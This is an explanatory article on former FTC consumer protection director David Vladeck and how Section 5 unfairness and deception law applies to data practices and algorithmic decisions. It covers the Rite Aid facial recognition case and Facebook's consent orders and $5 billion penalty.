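# David Vladeck on the Federal Trade Commission, algorithms and consumer protection

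## Who David Vladeck is and how the Federal Trade Commission enforces the law

David C. Vladeck is an American lawyer and a professor at Georgetown University Law Center in Washington, DC. From 2009 to 2013 he directed the Bureau of Consumer Protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal competition and consumer protection law. Since then he has argued, in articles and before Congress, about how far the FTC's old, very general powers apply to companies that collect personal data and use software to make decisions about people, and about what the agency lacks. Most of this work concerns privacy and data security, with little on generative AI.

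Before Vladeck joined the government, he often sued it. According to Georgetown Law, he spent more than 25 years at Public Citizen Litigation Group, a public interest law firm, the last ten as its director. The cases in the curriculum vitae of Vladeck (2023) include one from 1989 in which public health groups forced the FTC to regulate the promotion of smokeless tobacco. He also won two free speech cases that limited what regulators may do about marketing. In 1985 he represented a lawyer whom a state had disciplined over the illustrations in an advertisement, and in 1993 he represented an accountant who wanted to approach clients in person.

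He joined Georgetown's full-time faculty in 2002 and took leave for the FTC job, where he oversaw some 450 lawyers, investigators and other staff. Accounts differ on when he left. According to his curriculum vitae (Vladeck, 2019), he was director from April 2009 to January 2013, then a consultant to the FTC's chairman until December 2013. Back at Georgetown, he founded the Center on Privacy & Technology with Alvaro Bedoya, who later became an FTC commissioner. By 2023 Vladeck also sat on the boards of the National Consumer Law Center and the Center for Democracy and Technology, so he argues for a stronger FTC as both a former official and an advocate.

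### What counts as unfair or deceptive

The FTC's main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." The section does not list forbidden acts, and it covers both false claims about a diet pill and careless handling of customer data. Banks, nonprofits, and common carriers such as telephone companies largely fall outside the FTC's reach. "Unfair" and "deceptive" are charges with separate tests, and the FTC needs to prove only one.

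Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the statute, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n), which the FTC (2025) quotes in a memo on its enforcement powers. It has three parts, and a practice is unfair only if it meets all three:

1. The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers."
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

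A firm acts unfairly if it slips a monthly charge onto people's phone bills for a service they never ordered. The customers lose money, they could hardly have avoided a charge they had no reason to expect, and nobody but the firm gains. A gym that openly charges a very high price also leaves its members poorer, but it doesn't meet the second part of the test for unfairness because anyone can see the price and decline to join.

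The test for deception comes from the agency. The FTC (1983) set it out on October 14 of that year in a letter to a congressional committee, with two commissioners dissenting. It too has three elements:

1. There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

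The everyday example is bait and switch. A shop advertises a cheap refrigerator it does not intend to sell, then steers everyone who comes in toward an expensive one. The advertisement can break the law even if customers learn the truth before paying, because the false offer brought them into the shop.

The letter explains each element. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. It considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, so accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline. A company is not responsible for every foolish reading. For example, a baker may sell "Danish pastry" even if a few people believe that all of it comes from Denmark. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. It presumes that express claims, and claims about things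 like cost and safety, are material.

The FTC handles harm differently under the two tests. In a deception case, it treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept." If the false claim would have changed people's choices, the agency considers injury likely and doesn't have to prove it separately. In an unfairness case, it has to show a substantial injury and then weigh it against any benefits. Deception is therefore usually the easier charge against a company that broke a promise to its customers. The FTC can also use unfairness against a company that promised nothing, but it then has to make a harder argument about harm.

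### An enforcement case from start to finish

In the case of the firm with the phone bill charge, the FTC starts with an investigation, which it normally keeps out of public view. Its consumer protection lawyers use a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, testimony, written answers or physical objects. The firm can ask the commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the firm refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

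The next step is the complaint, a formal statement of the charges. The commission may issue one when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, which is well short of finding that they did. The commissioners decide, and the law used to stop a president from firing them because he disliked their choices. But the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can fire them, according to Masnick and Bode in *alvaro bedoya*, a collection of stories on the website Techdirt. Bedoya, who co-founded the Georgetown center with Vladeck, was one of the two dismissed commissioners who brought the case.

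The firm can fight the complaint or settle. If it fights, an administrative law judge holds something close to a trial and issues a first decision. Either side can appeal that decision to the full commission, and the firm can take the commission's decision to a federal court of appeals. If the firm settles, it signs a consent agreement in which it admits no liability, accepts an order that binds its future conduct, and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC publishes the proposed order, normally takes public comments for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. The final order is called a consent order or consent decree.

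After that the FTC has to watch the firm. The FTC says it monitors all its orders for compliance, though this does not show how closely. The whole agency had the equivalent of 1,128 full-time staff in fiscal year 2020, according to Vladeck (2021) in *Hearing on Protecting Consumer Privacy*. They also handled mergers and new investigations. The commission can also undo its own orders. In December 2025 it reopened and set aside a 2024 consent order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

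A firm that breaks a final FTC order owes a civil penalty (a fine paid to the US Treasury) for each violation. A federal district court, not the FTC, imposes the fine. At a US House of Representatives hearing on July 28, 2021, Vladeck said that the FTC usually refers the case to the Justice Department, which has to agree to take it. FTC lawyers then draft most of the court papers, and Justice Department lawyers review and file them. The largest penalty Vladeck cites, $5 billion from Facebook, came from a case about breaching an earlier order.

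### Why a first violation usually brings no fine

A company that breaks Section 5 for the first time has done something illegal, yet in most cases it pays no fine. The reason lies in what the statute attaches penalties to. The FTC memo gives three main triggers:

- The company has violated a final order against it.
- It has violated an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and it knew or should have known that the rule forbade the conduct.
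- It has done something that the FTC had already condemned in a fully litigated case against someone else, and it actually knew of that decision. The FTC usually proves this by showing that it had sent the company a copy or a synopsis.

The FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The phone bill firm, caught once, signs a consent order and promises to stop. It faces a fine only if the FTC catches it again.

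One argument for this arrangement is that a small company trying something new cannot always tell in advance what the FTC will call unfair, so the first order serves as a warning. Graham Dufault of the App Association, which represents small software companies, testified beside Vladeck in July 2021. He said that the law is deliberately broad and rather ambiguous, and that this is probably why Congress chose not to allow fines for a first offense. He put the possible penalty at up to $44,000 per violation. But many Section 5 cases involve no ambiguity. Companies already know that billing people for things they never ordered is wrong, and a firm that expects to be caught at most once has little reason to fear a penalty that starts with the second offense.

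Congress has made exceptions in many narrower consumer statutes, which treat a violation as the breach of an FTC rule and so allow a fine for a first offense. At the same hearing, Sally Greenberg of the National Consumers League cited the COVID-19 Consumer Protection Act of 2020 as a recent precedent for such penalties and said that the FTC had not abused it.

Getting refunds for consumers is separate from fining the company. The FTC can seek refunds under Section 19 of the act, but only after the administrative case and all court review of it have ended, and it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Section 13(b) was faster. It lets the FTC go straight to a federal court for an injunction, and for years the agency also used it to recover consumers' losses. The Supreme Court ended the use of Section 13(b) to recover losses in *AMG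 Capital Management* (2021). A House bill that year would have restored it.

### Two ways of making a rule

Breaking an FTC rule can bring a fine the first time, so it matters a great deal how easily the FTC can make rules. Vladeck's example at the July hearing was the national do-not-call registry. A telemarketer who calls a number on that list risks a substantial penalty because a public rule plainly forbids the call, and nobody has to argue about whether the call was unfair.

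Most US agencies make rules by notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone, and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. The FTC generally uses this procedure only where a statute directs it to write rules on a particular subject.

For rules that define unfair or deceptive practices in general, the FTC has had to follow a different procedure since 1975. People call it Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, after the act that created it. It adds several steps:

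- Before it starts, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent." A few bad cases will not do.
- The rule must define the forbidden practice "with specificity."
- The FTC must offer informal hearings, at which interested parties get a limited right to cross-examine.

Lawyers on different sides of the debate agree that Magnuson-Moss rulemaking is harder than notice-and-comment rulemaking. Thayer, in *If You're Worried About Lina Khan, Then Support Specific Authority Bills*, calls it a "strict formal rulemaking procedure." Dufault, who opposed giving the FTC general notice-and-comment power, told the House that Magnuson-Moss takes longer. The sides disagree about whether the extra steps are a useful check on an agency with such broad responsibilities or just prevent rules from being written.

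Besides following the procedure, somebody at the FTC has to want the rule. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, who now holds Vladeck's old job, told a privacy conference that "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law. Still, by October the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had proposed disclosure rules for the related practice of personalized pricing, which means showing people different prices based on data about them. Palomarez (2026) attacked the proposal from a business perspective in *Trump FTC Disappoints with Khan-tinued Biz Reg*.

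### Vladeck's main texts on the FTC

Vladeck has given his views in law review articles, a blog essay and testimony. The list below also includes some later appearances and one earlier article on a related subject.

- 2014: *Machines Without Principals: Liability Rules and Artificial Intelligence*, an article on who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm.
- 2015: *Charting the Course: The Federal Trade Commission's Second Hundred Years*, in the George Washington Law Review.
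- 2016: *Consumer Protection in an Era of Big Data Analytics*, in the Ohio Northern University Law Review.
- May 24, 2016: testimony to a House subcommittee on 17 bills about the FTC.
- Fall 2016: *Time to Stop Digging: Failed Attacks on FTC Authority to Obtain Consumer Redress*, in the magazine Antitrust.
- April 4, 2018: *Facebook, Cambridge Analytica, and the Regulator's Dilemma: Clueless or Venal?*, a blog essay listed on the Harvard Law Review's *David C. Vladeck* page.
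- 2021: *The Erosion on Equity and the Attack on the FTC's Redress Authority*, in the Montana Law Review.
- July 28, 2021: testimony to a House subcommittee on bills to change the FTC's powers.
- September 29, 2021: testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on consumer privacy and a proposed new FTC bureau.
- October 15, 2024: a podcast on children's safety online, Turner Lee, Vladeck and Engle (2024), in *Can social media platforms engage in their own self-regulation?*
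- August 8, 2025: *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars*, a Brookings Institution piece that features Vladeck and returns to the subject of the 2014 article.

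## Whether unfairness and deception law reaches decisions made by algorithms

Section 5 does not mention software. Vladeck has argued that the FTC can still use it against some of the harm companies do with personal data and automated decisions, but he also thinks the agency needs new legislation.

### Vladeck's argument

An early version of the argument concerns advertising. The law professor Ryan Calo had warned that companies could use what they know about people to manipulate their choices online. In *Digital Marketing, Consumer Protection, and the First Amendment*, Vladeck (2014) found the warning persuasive but thought Calo might underestimate what regulators could do about "some of the worst abuses" with their existing powers. Vladeck, who had won two free speech cases about marketing, also feared that some of Calo's proposed limits on speech would fail under the First Amendment.

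A year later, *Charting the Course* (Vladeck, 2015) described the harms that follow when companies collect and misuse personal data. Its examples include made-up debts, unauthorized card charges, predatory loans, and refusals of credit, housing, jobs or insurance that may rest on "nothing more than an algorithm crunching potentially inaccurate personal data."

The last of these harms falls on applicants. A company might gather data about a woman without asking her and get some of it wrong, and a landlord's software might then use that data to turn her down for an apartment. She would know that she didn't get the apartment, but she might never learn that a database had confused her with somebody who owed rent. Vladeck makes the related point in a footnote that a privacy harm can be obvious while its source is "often impossible to identify." He concludes that the law has to limit both what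 data companies collect and what they do with it.

The article has little evidence on how often such refusals happen. Vladeck cites one case as evidence, against the data company Spokeo, which paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle charges that it had marketed personal information to employers and recruiters. The FTC relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law on the files that lenders and employers use to judge people, and the case concerned the sale of data, not a decision made by a program.

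Vladeck chooses between the two Section 5 tests, deception and unfairness, on practical grounds. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case, in 1998, as a deception case because the website GeoCities had promised not to sell its users' information and then sold it. But a company that makes no promises about data has none to break, and Vladeck saw companies moving that way. He therefore wanted the FTC to use unfairness more against "unavoidable but serious harms," including harms that cost the victim no money. His precedents were cases about spyware and about a "revenge porn" website that posted nude photos of people, where the victims had suffered badly and the FTC had no workable deception claim. He also cited a 2015 appeals court ruling against the hotel company Wyndham, which confirmed that the FTC could use unfairness against a firm that failed to secure its customers' data.

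He also suggested that the FTC update its Unfairness Statement, the 1980 policy document that explains what counts as substantial injury. Under that statement, emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Vladeck wanted the statement to match "contemporary notions of legally cognizable harm," and cited two Supreme Court cases recognizing that aesthetic interests, such as the wish to observe an animal species, can support a lawsuit. Those cases only partly support his argument, because they are about who may sue, while the FTC must show "substantial injury" under a statute that it cannot change by revising a policy document.

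Vladeck's 2016 article, *Consumer Protection in an Era of Big Data Analytics*, opens with the wider subject of machines that help people make decisions. He cites driverless cars, surgical robots and computers that trade shares in microseconds as signs that science fiction's hopeful predictions are coming true. He also blames industrial robots for "enormous economic dislocation."

### A worked example: the shop that stops the wrong people

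The unfairness test is easier to apply to a shop than to the apartment or the loan, where much of the decision is hidden. Suppose a chain installs cameras that compare shoppers' faces with photos of suspected thieves. To use invented figures, the system issues 1,000 alerts in a year, and 900 of them are wrong.

**Injury.** In 600 of the 900 wrong alerts, the staff only watch the shopper from a distance. They tell another 250 people to leave, and each loses $20 in time and travel. They hold and search the other 50, who each lose $100 in missed work. The losses total $10,000. No single loss is large, but the FTC can add up small losses across many people.

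An innocent shopper would struggle to avoid the harm, because she cannot help resembling someone in a photo and probably doesn't know that the system exists. A sign at the door would help the chain's case a little, because people who object to cameras could shop elsewhere if there is another shop nearby. But a shopper who read the sign still wouldn't know that the system was about to mistake her for a thief.

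The 100 correct alerts each prevent a $200 theft, so the system saves $20,000. If only money counts, the benefits are twice the injury and the system passes.

The result changes if humiliation counts as harm. Another $10,000 of harm would make the two sides equal, which is about $33 for each of the 300 people whom the staff turned away or searched. Many people would want much more than $33 to put up with a public search.

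Vladeck's proposal conflicts with the position Beales and Muris (2015) take in *FTC Consumer Protection at 100*, published in the same issue of the George Washington Law Review. Beales and Muris, who had both held senior posts at the FTC, argue that since 2009, the year Vladeck arrived, the agency has at times tried to protect "dignity" and to stop "creepy" data collection, and that it has ignored the requirement of substantial injury in unfairness cases. They want the FTC to limit its privacy cases to practices that do real harm to consumers. They worry that if officials may decide for themselves how much weight to give an insult to dignity, they can condemn almost any practice they dislike. Their worry comes from the 1970s, when the agency tried to reshape whole industries by rule and, in their account, failed disastrously.

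That point is fair about the $33, which nobody can look up, but weaker about the refusals on Vladeck's list, since a person refused a job or a loan usually loses money. Beales and Muris also concede that the talk of dignity had made "little impact on FTC enforcement" so far.

The FTC can often avoid the argument by defining the practice more narrowly. Suppose trained staff could look at both photos before acting on an alert. Each check takes two minutes, at a wage of $18 an hour, and the checks weed out 800 of the wrong alerts along with 10 of the correct ones.

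| | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts that staff act on | 900 | 100 |
| Correct alerts that staff act on | 100 | 90 |
| Losses to innocent shoppers | $10,000 | about $1,100 |
| Thefts prevented | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Cost of the check | $0 | $600 |

The practice in question is now the failure to check. Skipping the check gains the chain $2,600 ($2,000 in prevented thefts and $600 in saved wages) and costs innocent shoppers about $8,900. That is unfair even if humiliation is given no weight. So a company can break the law by running a useful system carelessly.

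None of this makes the system deceptive, because the chain has not told anyone anything. A notice saying "We do not scan faces" would be deceptive if it would affect a reasonable shopper's decision to come in. A true statement could also mislead. If the shops had 100,000 visits that year, the system raised no false alarm in about 99 of every 100. A poster calling it "99% accurate" would lead most readers to think that an alert is nearly always right, when nine out of ten are wrong.

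The FTC has already applied deception law to one scoring system. *That's Unfair! Or is it?* (Hirsch, 2015) describes how CompuCredit, a credit card company, used a "behavioral" model to cut the credit of customers who paid for things like marriage counseling, psychotherapy or billiards. The FTC sued the company in 2008 and treated its failure to tell customers about the scoring as deceptive. On that charge, the agency didn't have to prove that cutting people's credit for seeing a therapist was unfair.

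### The Rite Aid case

In December 2023 the FTC brought a case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid that was very similar to the example. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. When the system matched a shopper to the company's watchlist, it alerted employees. The FTC alleged that employees then followed people around, banned them from stores, accused them of crimes in front of friends and family, searched them or called the police. The system had picked the wrong person many times.

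Some of the errors were absurd. CBS News reported that in one five-day period the system issued more than 900 alerts for a single person on the watchlist, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another time, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother said she missed work because the girl was so distraught. If the FTC could consider only financial harm, it could count the mother's lost pay but not the search of her daughter.

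The agency charged Rite Aid with unfairness and built the case on carelessness, as in the second version of the example. Its press release lists several failures:

- Rite Aid did not keep low-quality images out of the system, which made false matches more likely.
- It did not regularly test the system's accuracy once the system was in use, or track how often it was wrong.
- It did not properly train the employees who acted on the alerts. When it later required them to report bad matches, it did not make sure that they did.

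Rite Aid also failed to keep accurate records of the alerts' outcomes, so nobody can fill in the table above for its stores. The FTC argued that without testing or tracking, Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to believe that any given alert was likely to be right, yet kept telling employees to act on them. This argument matters for other automated decisions because it means a company cannot protect itself by not measuring its mistakes.

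The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms it had developed from them. The company said it disagreed with the allegations but was glad to have reached an agreement. Because it settled, no court ruled on whether the FTC had applied the unfairness test correctly. The agency also had an advantage it would lack against most companies, because Rite Aid was already under a 2010 order on data security, which the FTC accused it of violating.

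### The dispute over discrimination

The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid's system was especially likely to misidentify shoppers who were Black, Latino, Asian or female. If a third of the customers in the example were Black and received 600 of the 900 wrong alerts, the losses would still be $10,000 and the benefits would still be $20,000. The FTC has to measure how much harm there is, but none of the three parts of the Section 5 test depends on which group suffers it.

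Congress has passed separate laws against discrimination, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which name the groups they protect. That is a good reason to doubt that unfairness covers discrimination. A company could argue that the FTC should not turn a section that doesn't mention discrimination into a general discrimination law. But this argument shows only that a disparity is not enough by itself to make a practice unfair. If staff search a shopper because a system matched her wrongly, she has suffered an injury, and it still counts even if the system makes that mistake more often with people of her race.

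In a speech summarized by LexBlog (2020), Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, suggested that the agency could use unfairness against an algorithm that excludes people from a benefit or opportunity because they belong to a protected group. She also said the FTC might have trouble showing that people could not reasonably avoid the harm and that benefits did not outweigh it. For a loan, the second looks harder to show. Applicants can hardly avoid a model they have never heard of, but the lender will reply that the model predicts who repays and so makes credit cheaper for everyone else.

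Hirsch, a law professor, considers a lender that uses data to predict who will develop diabetes and refuses to lend to them. Some of these people look after themselves and never get the disease, so they are denied loans needlessly. But the practice may also lower the overall cost of credit. Hirsch thinks the unfairness test suits such cases because it already requires the FTC to weigh harms against benefits. He would have the agency decide which harms count by looking to "established public policies," meaning existing laws, so that it does not have to settle philosophical questions about equality.

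Hirsch's clearest example begins with the retailer Target, which used purchases of about two dozen products to work out which customers were probably pregnant. Target used the predictions to send coupons. Hirsch asks what would happen if it used them to deny job interviews to women with high pregnancy scores. That would already violate discrimination law, and the FTC could treat that law as evidence of harm. A model can have the same effect without using sex or race if it relies on something correlated with them. Hirsch cites *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, which collects examples.

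Hirsch's solution is less secure than he suggests. The statute lets the FTC consider public policy along with other evidence, but public policy "may not serve as a primary basis" for finding a practice unfair. The agency can therefore cite discrimination law to show that an injury is serious, but it still has to prove the injury and weigh it. Hirsch also relied on an early ruling in the Wyndham case. As Vladeck noted, the appeals court later upheld the FTC's authority, but the case concerned a hotel company's data security and doesn't settle what the FTC may do about a lender's predictions.

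A year after the speech, Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021), in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, argued that the FTC should apply Section 5 and its other laws "aggressively" to algorithms. They traced harm to three design flaws: bad data, bad conclusions and a failure to test. They added that even a sophisticated algorithm can do harm by discriminating through stand-ins for race or sex, relying on mass surveillance, or weakening competition. The design flaws fit the unfairness test well, and the Rite Aid case two years later was largely about a failure to test.

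Some of their best-known examples would be difficult cases for the FTC. Amazon built a hiring program that learned from past résumés, mostly from men, and the program marked women down. Amazon dropped it before using it. The International Baccalaureate, which runs a high school diploma program, canceled its exams during the pandemic and used an algorithm to predict students' scores. The algorithm relied partly on each school's past results, which probably hurt strong students at poor schools, and some students reportedly lost scholarships or college places. But the International Baccalaureate is a nonprofit, so the FTC probably could not act against it. Slaughter and colleagues acknowledge limits to the agency's existing powers and also discuss a new FTC rule and new legislation.

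The advocacy group Upturn (2022) is more confident. It asked the FTC for a rule applying unfairness directly to discrimination, arguing that discriminatory practices "often easily satisfy" the three-part test. That is plausible when the system is also careless, as Rite Aid's allegedly was, because the company gains little from its mistakes. It is much less clear when an accurate model makes money for a lender but shuts out a protected group. The FTC would then have to show that the harm to the people refused outweighs a real benefit to everyone else, and a specific discrimination law may give it a better case.

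### FTC inquiries into AI companies

The FTC has since begun to ask how Section 5 applies to companies that build AI models, as well as to those that use them on customers. In July 2023 it opened an investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with a 20-page civil investigative demand, according to The Regulatory Review. The demand covered privacy, data security and the risk of harm to consumers, including to their reputations.

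Either test could apply. If OpenAI had exaggerated how accurate or private ChatGPT was, the FTC could allege deception. If ChatGPT falsely told users that a man was a criminal, unfairness would be the more natural charge, because he may never have used ChatGPT or read OpenAI's promises. He could not have avoided the harm, but the FTC would again have to decide how much a damaged reputation is worth if he can't point to a lost job or customer.

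Jessica Rich, another former director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, told Built In that FTC investigations generally take a year or two. Vladeck does not appear to have commented publicly on the OpenAI inquiry.

Under the current administration, the bureau's director, Mufarrige, has shown interest in AI but not in new rules about it. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025) called privacy and artificial intelligence "two topics of enormous significance." In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) said that the commission "plays a vital role" in markets. He gave both speeches in his own name, and they do not bind the agency.

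The FTC has continued to investigate nonetheless. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives under its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models.

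## Consent orders and the Facebook case

FTC cases against technology companies usually end in consent orders rather than trials, so the effect of Section 5 depends heavily on what these orders require and whether the agency enforces them. Facebook signed its first order while Vladeck ran the Bureau of Consumer Protection, and people have argued over it ever since.

### The 2011 settlement

On November 29, 2011, the FTC announced eight charges against Facebook and a proposed order to settle them. Most of the charges concerned promises that Facebook had broken. It shared personal information with advertisers after saying it would not, and it claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" program but didn't.

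The charge that mattered most later was about apps made by other companies. If Ana shared her profile with "Friends Only" and her friend Ben installed a quiz app, the app's developer could collect Ana's information through Ben, even though she had never heard of the quiz.

The order had five main terms:

- Facebook may not misrepresent the privacy or security of users' information.
- It must get users' express consent before it makes changes that override their privacy settings.
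- It must block all access to a user's material within 30 days after the user deletes the account.
- It must run a comprehensive privacy program that covers new and existing products.
- It must hire an outside firm to check that program within 180 days, and again every two years for 20 years.

Facebook paid nothing, but each later violation could cost it up to $16,000.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had filed complaints that helped start the case. During the comment period, it asked the FTC to also require Facebook to publish as much of the outside audits as possible and to stop building facial recognition profiles without consent. The FTC adopted the order unchanged in August 2012, according to the chronology in EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

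The final vote was 3-1, with one commissioner not taking part. The FTC said the dissenter, J. Thomas Rosch, objected to Facebook's express denial of liability and worried that the order might not clearly cover every statement made "in the Facebook environment." The majority replied that Facebook would be liable for a broad range of deceptive conduct.

### Cambridge Analytica and the 2018 essay

According to EPIC, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order from 2012 to 2018, despite numerous complaints. In March 2018, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had obtained the records of as many as 87 million users from an app developer. The developer had collected most of them the way Ben's quiz got access to Ana's profile. The FTC confirmed on March 26 that it was investigating.

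Vladeck responded on April 4 with an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, titled as a question about whether Facebook was clueless or venal. He began by calling the affair "just the latest in a long line of privacy missteps." Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, summarized and answered the essay later that month in *Facebook in the Spotlight*. According to Hoofnagle, Vladeck distinguished clueless companies from venal ones, implied that Facebook was venal, and suggested "a series of reforms" to rein it in. Hoofnagle does not list the reforms. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, read the essay the same way in *"Venality" Must Have Consequences* and called on the FTC to fine or restructure Facebook if it had broken the order.

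Clueless and venal companies need different remedies. A clueless company lets Ben's quiz see Ana's profile because nobody there has checked what apps can see. An order that makes it hire privacy staff and review its products may well solve the problem. A venal company knows what the quiz can see and allows it because it profits. It can hire the same staff, accept the expense, and carry on. To change its behavior, the FTC has to remove the profit or take the decision away from the company. The 2012 order, with its privacy program and periodic checks, was much better suited to a clueless company.

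Hoofnagle called Vladeck's critique "insightful and trenchant" but thought it misjudged Mark Zuckerberg, the founder who controls Facebook. He saw Zuckerberg as an ideological man who sincerely believed that the free flow of information mattered more than privacy. Hoofnagle concluded that the FTC should either get Zuckerberg to take privacy seriously or threaten his control of the company.

Hoofnagle also wanted the FTC to hold Facebook's executives personally liable. The agency often does this at small firms, where the person in charge may have approved the false advertisement, but rarely at large ones. He pointed to an internal memo in which a Facebook executive, Andrew Bosworth, defended "questionable contact importing practices" as a way of connecting people. Hoofnagle thought the FTC could treat such encouragement as direct participation in deception, and that the prospect of a 20-year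 personal order would frighten other executives.

Other critics blamed the FTC. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's president, told Victor (2018), in *FTC failed to enforce Facebook consent decree, critics charge amid firestorm*, that it was "a little bit ironic" to hear calls for enforcement from people who had been at the agency and could have acted. This criticism is only partly fair to Vladeck. He left as director about five months after the order became final, and the agency had five more years to act. However, the FTC later alleged that Facebook had removed an important privacy disclosure four months after the order became final, while Vladeck was still director.

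### Whether the FTC could enforce the order

The FTC can fine a company for violating an order only if it shows that the company broke a specific term. Hoofnagle considered three terms that the agency might use against Facebook and thought that none would make an easy case.

The ban on misrepresentation was the most direct provision. But Facebook offered a setting that would have kept Ana's information from Ben's quiz, and basic profile information is not especially sensitive. US law lets companies share many kinds of data, even financial data, unless the customer opts out. The FTC would have to show that Facebook's version of this common arrangement was misleading.

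The requirement to get consent before sharing looked stronger, but Facebook had negotiated an exception that let users forward information about one another, as people do with a retweet. Hoofnagle thought the plain wording of the exception probably also covered Ben passing Ana's profile to the quiz.

The remaining issue was Facebook's privacy program. The FTC could argue that a reasonable program would have included audits of app developers. Facebook could answer that businesses often rely on contracts when they give confidential information to other firms, and that auditing thousands of developers would be slow and expensive.

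These difficulties come partly from how the FTC makes orders. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* (2018), an article for privacy professionals, argues that consent orders are "contracts, not privacy law." The company's lawyers negotiate every clause and try to limit the order's scope. If the company does something wrong again, the conduct may fall outside the order, and the FTC then has to start over, which in effect allows the company a second violation without penalty.

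According to the same article, Vladeck and Jessica Rich had "vigorously defended" the original order. In *Forcing Facebook to Behave* (Roberts 2018), Vladeck argued that consent decrees were a fairly new tool for privacy and that the FTC was still learning how to use them. That is a reason to expect better orders, but it doesn't answer the point about contracts. By 2021 Vladeck had largely accepted that point. He told the Senate that making policy through individual cases is slow and does not always produce clear standards, and he asked for a comprehensive privacy law.

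Even if the FTC proved a violation, it would have to decide how many violations there had been. Hot Air's *How the government could fix Facebook* (2018) describes the fine as $16,000 per violation per day. At that rate, the total depends almost entirely on the method of counting:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Largest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| The failure to audit apps, counted once | 1 | $16,000 |
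| Each day of that failure, August 2012 to June 2018 | about 2,100 | about $34 million |
| Each user record that Cambridge Analytica obtained | 87 million | about $1.4 trillion |

Hoofnagle expected the FTC to be cautious, because it dislikes litigation and Facebook had a reputation for fighting hard. In a European case, Facebook had asked for dismissal because the court used the English words "browser" and "cookie" instead of Dutch ones. Still, he was optimistic, predicting that the investigation would uncover other wrongdoing and push Facebook to settle.

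Vladeck was more confident about the size of the fine, telling Roberts, a journalist at Fortune, in December 2018 that it would be "in the ten figures," meaning at least $1 billion. Zuckerberg had said publicly that he did not believe Facebook had broken the order. (The Fortune article wrongly dates the first order to 2009.)

### The $5 billion penalty

Vladeck's forecast was right. On July 24, 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, which the agency called the largest penalty ever imposed on a company for violating consumers' privacy. The penalty came to about $57 for each record that Cambridge Analytica obtained.

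The agency used two of the three theories that Hoofnagle had doubted. It alleged misrepresentation, because users who chose the most restrictive sharing settings could still have their data passed to their friends' apps unless they found a separate page and opted out. It also alleged that Facebook's privacy program was unreasonable, because Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access to data, and how strictly it enforced its own rules often depended on whether it made money from the developer. If that is true, it is good evidence that Facebook was "venal."

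Hoofnagle was also right about other wrongdoing. The FTC alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for a security feature and used them for advertising, and that it had misled tens of millions of people about facial recognition. Facebook settled, so no court tested any of these theories at trial.

The fine came with a new 20-year order, which the FTC now calls the 2020 order because it took effect that year. It requires Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying with its privacy program, and he faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.

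Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, explained why in a 2022 lecture, which The Regulatory Review published as *Lessons from the FTC’s Facebook Saga*. He blamed commissioners over several administrations for sending "armies" of staff after small scams while giving them too little to police Facebook. In his account, the 2019 settlement then repeated the mistake:

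- It gave Facebook's executives, including Zuckerberg, an unusual immunity for past conduct. A senior official largely admitted at the press conference, Chopra said, that the FTC had given up seeking Zuckerberg's testimony and documents in exchange for a higher fine.
- Shareholders have to approve the members of the privacy committee, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.
- Facebook could still decide for itself how much data to collect and what to do with it, as long as it documented its decisions.

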